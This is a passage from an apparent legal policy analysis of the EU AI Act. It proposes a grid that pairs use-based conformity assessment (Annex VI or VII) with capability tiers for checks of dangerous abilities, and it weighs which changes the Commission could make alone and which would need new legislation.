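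The two approaches cover different faults in the assistant. Internal control covers errors and discrimination in hiring, but not whether the model can attack a network. An examination of the model's cyber abilities would not cover errors or discrimination in hiring.

The gap is largest for the agent. The developer of the underlying model has duties under Article 55, but nobody has to assess the agent before a company connects it to its servers. The ladder would require the strictest procedure for the agent even if its provider described it as a simple programming aid.

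### A grid with two axes

A grid could keep both kinds of check. For example, a system's use would determine how the provider shows compliance with the essential requirements, and its capability tier would determine who checks for dangerous abilities.

| Capability tier | No listed use | Listed use under internal control, such as hiring | Use that needs a notified body, such as most emotion recognition |
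|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Annex VI | Annex VII |
| 2 | A1 | Annex VI and A1 | Annex VII and A1 |
| 3 | B with C2 | Annex VI, and B with C2 | Annex VII, and B with C2 |
| 4 | H1 plus tests by the assessor | Annex VI, and H1 plus tests by the assessor | Annex VII, and H1 plus tests by the assessor |

The CV ranker still uses internal control under Annex VI, and the recipe app needs no assessment. The assistant needs internal control for hiring and an outside examination of its cyber abilities. The agent has no listed use, so it needs only the outside examination of its dangerous abilities. Where both columns require a notified body, one body with the right expertise could audit the company once and use the results for both.

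A simpler grid would apply only the stricter of the two procedures. That would save work, but the assistant's provider could then replace a check for discrimination with a stricter but unrelated check for hacking.

The grid also leaves open whether a highly capable hiring assistant should move from Annex VI to Annex VII. The best reason to move it is that recruiters can ask it anything, which makes its errors hard to estimate. This reason concerns generality rather than capability, since a weak chatbot is just as open-ended. Legislators could address it by requiring Annex VII for general-purpose systems in certain uses.

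Testing the same model repeatedly would be wasteful. If a hundred companies built products on one model, its developer could obtain the capability certificate, and each company would only have to show that its own tools and changes didn't move the product into a higher tier. This would leave the most difficult assessments to the few companies that train such models. A company that gave the model access to a power grid's control software would still need a new examination, because the certificate couldn't cover what the model might do there.

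### What the Commission could change by itself

Article 43(6), as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to move the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III from internal control to all or part of Annex VII. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Parliament or the Council can block such a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

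The power covers only systems that are already high-risk, so it excludes the software agent. The Commission could use it to apply Annex VII but no other module, so it couldn't introduce B with C2. A notified body would still judge the system against the essential requirements, which don't cover whether a hiring assistant can attack a network.

The Commission might try to apply Annex VII only to the most capable systems within a use, for example hiring tools built on models with systemic risk. It could argue that the power to cover all hiring tools includes the power to cover some. An opponent could reply that the legislators sorted systems by use, and that the EU treaties don't allow them to delegate the essential elements of a law. The outcome is uncertain, but an act limited to one use and a few procedural steps would be easier to defend than a general set of capability tiers. For instance,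 the Commission could require general-purpose hiring assistants to undergo the tests in point 4.4 but not the full audit.

Article 43(5) lets the Commission update Annexes VI and VII in light of technical progress. It could oblige notified bodies to follow the state of the art, as Module H1 does, or add a basic test to internal control. These changes would be useful, but they would apply only to systems that already follow one of the procedures in these annexes.

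The Commission can also add uses to Annex III under Article 7. It must stay within the eight areas already listed and show that the new use is at least as risky as the existing ones. Among other factors, it must weigh how autonomously the system acts. Agents that maintain a power grid's software might fall under critical infrastructure, but writing software in general is not one of the areas. A newly added use outside biometrics would start under internal control, so the Commission would also need Article 43(6) to require a notified body.

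### New legislation and the revision of the framework

A full ladder or grid would need new legislation. Parliament and the Council would have to define the tiers, write a requirement for dangerous abilities and decide who may assess the highest ones. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they can amend the Act quickly, since they signed it on 8 July 2026, less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. But its main purpose was to delay and simplify duties, and adding an outside assessment for the most powerful AI companies would probably take longer.

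By contrast, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus changes are mostly cosmetic. Grading confined to a few very capable models would avoid some of this criticism, because most companies that complain about the Act would never reach the higher tiers.

The revision of the New Legislative Framework is a less direct route, because legislators would still have to write any new module into the AI Act or the product laws. Jacobs and colleagues contrast this with changes to the accreditation regulation, which would take effect immediately but mainly concern accreditation and market surveillance.

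The revision could still help with updates. According to Ashton, the Commission's 2022 evaluation found that the framework focuses on when a product first goes on sale, while a circular economy may require new assessments after repair or recycling. Updating an AI model raises much the same questions as repairing a product about which changes require a new assessment and how much of the old one remains valid. A general rule for modified products could make module B with C2 more practical for software, even if it was not written for AI.

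The industry group Orgalim objects to the growing number of new laws that depart from the framework's principles. Ashton reports that BusinessEurope, an employers' association, wants the Commission to check every new proposal for consistency with the framework during drafting. A ladder made of existing modules would meet these objections better than new procedures for AI, though the added tests and the ban on in-house bodies would still depart from the framework.

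By September 2026 the Commission had a draft of the European Product Act, its name for the package that includes the revision. Kroet (2026) reported in *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* that the Commission planned to publish the draft on 6 October. It proposed the reform of standard-setting that day, but the status of the part on the modules is less clear. Press accounts of the draft focus on imports, online marketplaces and enforcement. For example, *Konec jedovatých hraček*, in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, describes stricter checks on the representatives that foreign manufacturers must have in the EU. None of these accounts suggests that the Commission intends to grade AI by capability, so legislators who wanted such modules would do better to amend the AI Act.
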